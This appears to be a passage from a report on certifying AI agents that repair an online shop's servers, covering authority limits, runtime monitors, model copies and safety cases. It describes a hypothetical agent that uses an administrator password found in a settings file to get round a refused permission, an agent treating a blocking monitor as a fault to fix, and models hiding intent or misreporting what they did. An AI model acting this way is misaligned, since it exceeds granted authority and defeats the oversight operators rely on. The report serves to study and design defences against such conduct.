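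The agent can also make a change in stages. It might try a new setting on one server, wait ten minutes, try it on ten more, and then change the rest. If the setting crashes the first server within those ten minutes, the shop loses one server out of 400. Staging does not protect against a setting that takes six hours to cause trouble, because by then the setting has passed every stage.

### Recovering or exceeding authority

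Suppose the agent tries to move the old files and the system refuses permission. The refusal is a fault if the agent's permission expired by mistake, but an engineer may have withdrawn it deliberately. The agent finds an administrator's password in a settings file and uses it to move the files, which keeps the shop open.

A monitor that checks only the goal, "keep the shop taking orders", would count this as a successful recovery, and an engineer might have chosen the same repair. But the company had not authorised the agent to make it, and the same behaviour could expose customers' data next time. The monitor therefore needs a separate statement of the permitted actions, L, as well as the goal, G. The agent recovers within its authority if it reaches G, or a safe state, using only actions in L. If it uses any other action, it exceeds its authority even if it reaches G. L cannot be derived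 from G, because a forbidden action may be the quickest way to reach the goal.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had exceeded the intended limits of tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI now treats this as a reason to withhold a model. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra would push ahead without asking permission and was not always honest about what it had done. A company should therefore not rely on an agent's own account of whether it stayed within its limits.

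Long tasks increase the risk of unwanted actions because persistence gives a model more opportunities to take them, as OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains. If an agent had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of exceeding its authority at each step, the risk of it doing so at least once would be 0.2% in a 20-step repair and 18% in a 2,000-step overnight run.

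Written instructions are an unreliable way to limit what an agent does. Wang and colleagues note that many agent programs discard the oldest part of a long record to make room, and important early instructions can be lost with it. They recommend giving each agent only the privileges it needs. The shop can enforce this through the agent's account, for example by denying it permission to delete backups or read passwords. Any agents it calls on need the same restrictions, or it could pass them work it is not allowed to do itself.

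Under strict limits, the shop will stay closed on some nights because the only repair is outside those limits. The company can grant extra authority in advance for particular emergencies, but it has to predict them.

### What a simple monitor can check

In the Simplex design, a verified monitor keeps an unverified function within limits. *Just-in-Time Certification* (Rushby, 2007) describes a version that suits the shop well. Software that is not critical itself may use a critical resource, and a monitor can block any use that breaks the agreed protocol. Here the resource is the orders database, and the protocol might bar servers from using the new copy until the two copies match, and bar anyone from deleting the old copy before morning.

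Rushby also argues that checking during operation can be more credible than checking during design. Designers have to anticipate every future state, but a check during operation has to consider only the states the system can reach from its present one. The shop's monitor has to check only whether the next action, from the current state, would break a rule, instead of examining 10¹⁶ sequences.

Some dangers are difficult to detect because they depend on meaning. A simple program can check a file's age and size and whether a backup exists, but not whether the file is the only record of a customer's complaint. The agent can also write a script containing many commands, so a monitor that reads only the command to run the script would miss what the script does. Enforcing the limits in the database and file system is more reliable, because every script has to go through those systems.

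The monitor should run on a machine and under an account that the agent cannot change. An agent trained to remove obstacles to a repair might treat a monitor that blocks it as another fault to fix.

A second language model could judge more of the meaning, but engineers cannot verify it as they can a short list of rules. How well it works also depends on what the agent reveals. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes out its intention to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out of its written reasoning.

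### Copies of one model

The company might run five copies of the agent and accept the diagnosis that most of them give. How much this helps depends on why the model makes mistakes.

Suppose five copies of a model decide by majority vote, and each copy is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, at least three copies will be wrong only 0.9% of the time. But if half of the mistakes come from something the model learned wrongly, so that every copy is wrong in 5% of cases, the majority will be wrong in just over 5% of cases, and adding more copies will hardly reduce that figure.

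Copies of one model have much more in common than the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and even those programmers made many of the same mistakes. Using models from different developers may help, but the ReInBench results do not show that one would detect another's dangerous mistakes. Rushby also doubts that different kinds of evidence are independent, since two kinds of test can miss the same fault. For example, if a company tests its agent with faults written by the same model the agent uses, the agent and the test faults may leave out the same situations.

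Copies of an agent can also interfere with each other even when each follows its instructions, as Amazon's automation did in its 2025 outage. A company could let only one of its agents change a service at a time. But that would not limit the total load if thousands of companies used the same model and a cloud failure led all their agents to move data to the same backup region at once.

### Evidence that goes out of date

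The shop's agent completes ten repairs a night. After 30 nights with no harmful repair, the company can put a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the chance that a repair does harm, if the repairs are independent and similar to future ones. If the developer replaces the model every 60 nights, no version completes more than 600 repairs, so the lowest achievable limit is about 0.5%, which still allows an average of one harmful repair every 20 nights.

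This calculation treats each version as new, although evidence from an older version may still have some value. Lee and colleagues warn that developers may update a model without notifying the organization using it. The shop can avoid unannounced updates by running a version it controls, but it will eventually want improvements.

The operating conditions change too, because the shop's engineers install new software by day. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, limits its main claim to a system "operating within its defined scope" and makes that claim depend on continued oversight and retesting. The shop could apply this by withdrawing the agent's authority over any changed service until the agent passes new practice repairs. This is more demanding than approving one fixed operational design domain,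 and it could leave the agent unable to help the night after a major update, when faults may be most likely.

Incident reporting carries over better than failure rates, because one incident can reveal a weakness even when nobody knows how common it is. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after it failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not caught. The company then built tests from those incidents and found that better results on the tests led to safer behaviour in use. This is OpenAI's own account, and tests built from past incidents cover only failures like those already seen. Still, incident reports could help other users of the same model, much as an upset on one Boeing 777 led the FAA to change the software on every aircraft with that unit.

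The agent also has many more possible responses to a fault than a traditional system does. A jet engine fault allows four responses, so engineers can test each one thoroughly, but the agent can combine commands into repairs that nobody has tried. The company could make certification much easier by restricting the agent to restarting, restoring an old setting, switching to the standby and waiting for staff, though it would then do little that a script could not.

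### Whole-system assurance or broad competence

The argument for assuring the whole system instead of trusting the model draws on Bloomfield and Rushby's work. Rushby explains that the FAA certifies whole aeroplanes, engines and propellers, with no separate approval for software, because safety is a property of the complete system. His example is a jet engine and its thrust reverser, which redirects the exhaust to slow the aircraft after landing. The engine must stay at idle while the reverser's doors are unlatched, or the thrust could blow them off. Engineers who looked only at the messages between the two control programs would not discover this requirement. Similarly, the shop's agent might free space by moving files that the accounting system needs at 5 a.m., and no study of the model alone would reveal that dependency.

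Under this approach, safety should depend mainly on the permissions, checkpoints, backups and monitors, because engineers can understand and test those. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but the safety argument would not require it to be free of mistakes.

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether evidence can distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure they discuss is

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)),

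where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing evidence e if the claim c is true, and P(e | ¬c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A value near zero means that the evidence is worth little. They generally recommend using the idea informally, but numbers make the point clearer.

Suppose the claim is that the agent respects its limits even when they block a repair, and the evidence is that it broke no limits in 20 practice repairs. If none of those repairs ran into a limit, an agent that breaks limits when blocked would be just as likely to produce this result, so the measure is zero. If all 20 did, an untrustworthy agent that breaks a limit in 10% of such cases would still have a 12% chance of passing, and the measure would be about 0.78. The company therefore learns much more by testing the agent on repairs that its limits obstruct.

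The argument for broad competence is that some faults will be ones nobody listed. Permissions and monitors are also written in advance, so they can block the right response. The captain of the Airbus A340 saved his second engine by going against the procedure for a fuel leak. A script that deletes files older than 30 days will do so whatever they contain, but a capable agent might open one and recognize the company's only backup, or work out that waiting until morning is better than attempting a risky repair. Scripts cannot make such judgments in situations their authors never considered.

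A rough calculation shows when competence would matter. Suppose scripts repair 99% of listed faults and no unlisted ones, while the agent repairs 95% of listed faults and 60% of unlisted ones. If u is the share of faults that are unlisted, the agent repairs more overall when

0.95(1 − u) + 0.6u > 0.99(1 − u),

which is true when u is above 6.25%. These percentages are invented, and the comparison ignores harm. An agent that repairs a few more faults but occasionally destroys the database would be a bad exchange.

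The two positions agree more than they seem to, since a competent agent can work within enforced limits, but they conflict when the only good repair is outside those limits. In a fair trial, engineers who had not seen the scripts or the limits would choose the faults, and the company would inject each one into a copy of the shop. It would compare scripts, an agent with enforced limits, and the same agent with its limits only in written instructions. Some faults should have no permitted repair, and for others the best response should be to wait.

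If enforced limits prevented most of the permanent damage and blocked few good repairs, the trial would support whole-system assurance. If the agent with written limits repaired many more faults and caused no more permanent damage, the trial would support relying on competence. Counting the repairs would be fairly quick, but showing that fewer than one repair in 1,000 involves a destructive action would take about 3,000 repairs with no destructive actions. I know of no such published trial, and the self-recovery rates in ReInBench cannot replace it because they include no comparison with scripts.

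### Current safety-case proposals

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate over safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, as "nascent". In January 2026, Lee and colleagues made one of the more detailed proposals, which classifies the claims, arguments and evidence a developer might use and provides reusable patterns for problems such as frequent updates and capabilities discovered during testing.

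When there is no agreed right answer to evaluate against, one pattern has the developer compare the system's risk with that of whatever it replaces. The shop could claim that its agent causes no more harm than an engineer on call, but perhaps nobody has measured how much harm the engineer causes. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that such baselines are often uncertified. They also propose software that updates the safety case after each round of design or testing, a validator for government bodies or accredited reviewers, and a registry that keeps approved versions. This would help the shop track which evidence belongs to which model. Their case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, so it does not test the approach on an agent that has to reverse its own actions.

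OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they include records that nobody can alter and live monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

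The newspaper also reports OpenAI's caveat that the guidelines apply only to this kind of training, not to models in use inside or outside the company. They are therefore not a safety case for recovery in deployed systems. For example, the automatic pause normally leaves a training run in a state that developers can inspect, but pausing the shop's agent could leave its database only partly moved.

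In November, OpenAI extended its approach to cover deployment, and it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI employees and another before wider release. These reviews can provide some evidence about the model, but they cannot establish that the shop's backups work or that its permissions are correct, so the shop has to show this itself.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed that developers show adequate safeguards before a model passes each in a series of capability thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and that they leave open how to enforce them. A threshold could trigger a closer review of the shop's agent when its model changes. The review would still need to test whether the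 agent can reverse a failed repair and whether it will stop when it lacks permission, because perplexity doesn't measure either.
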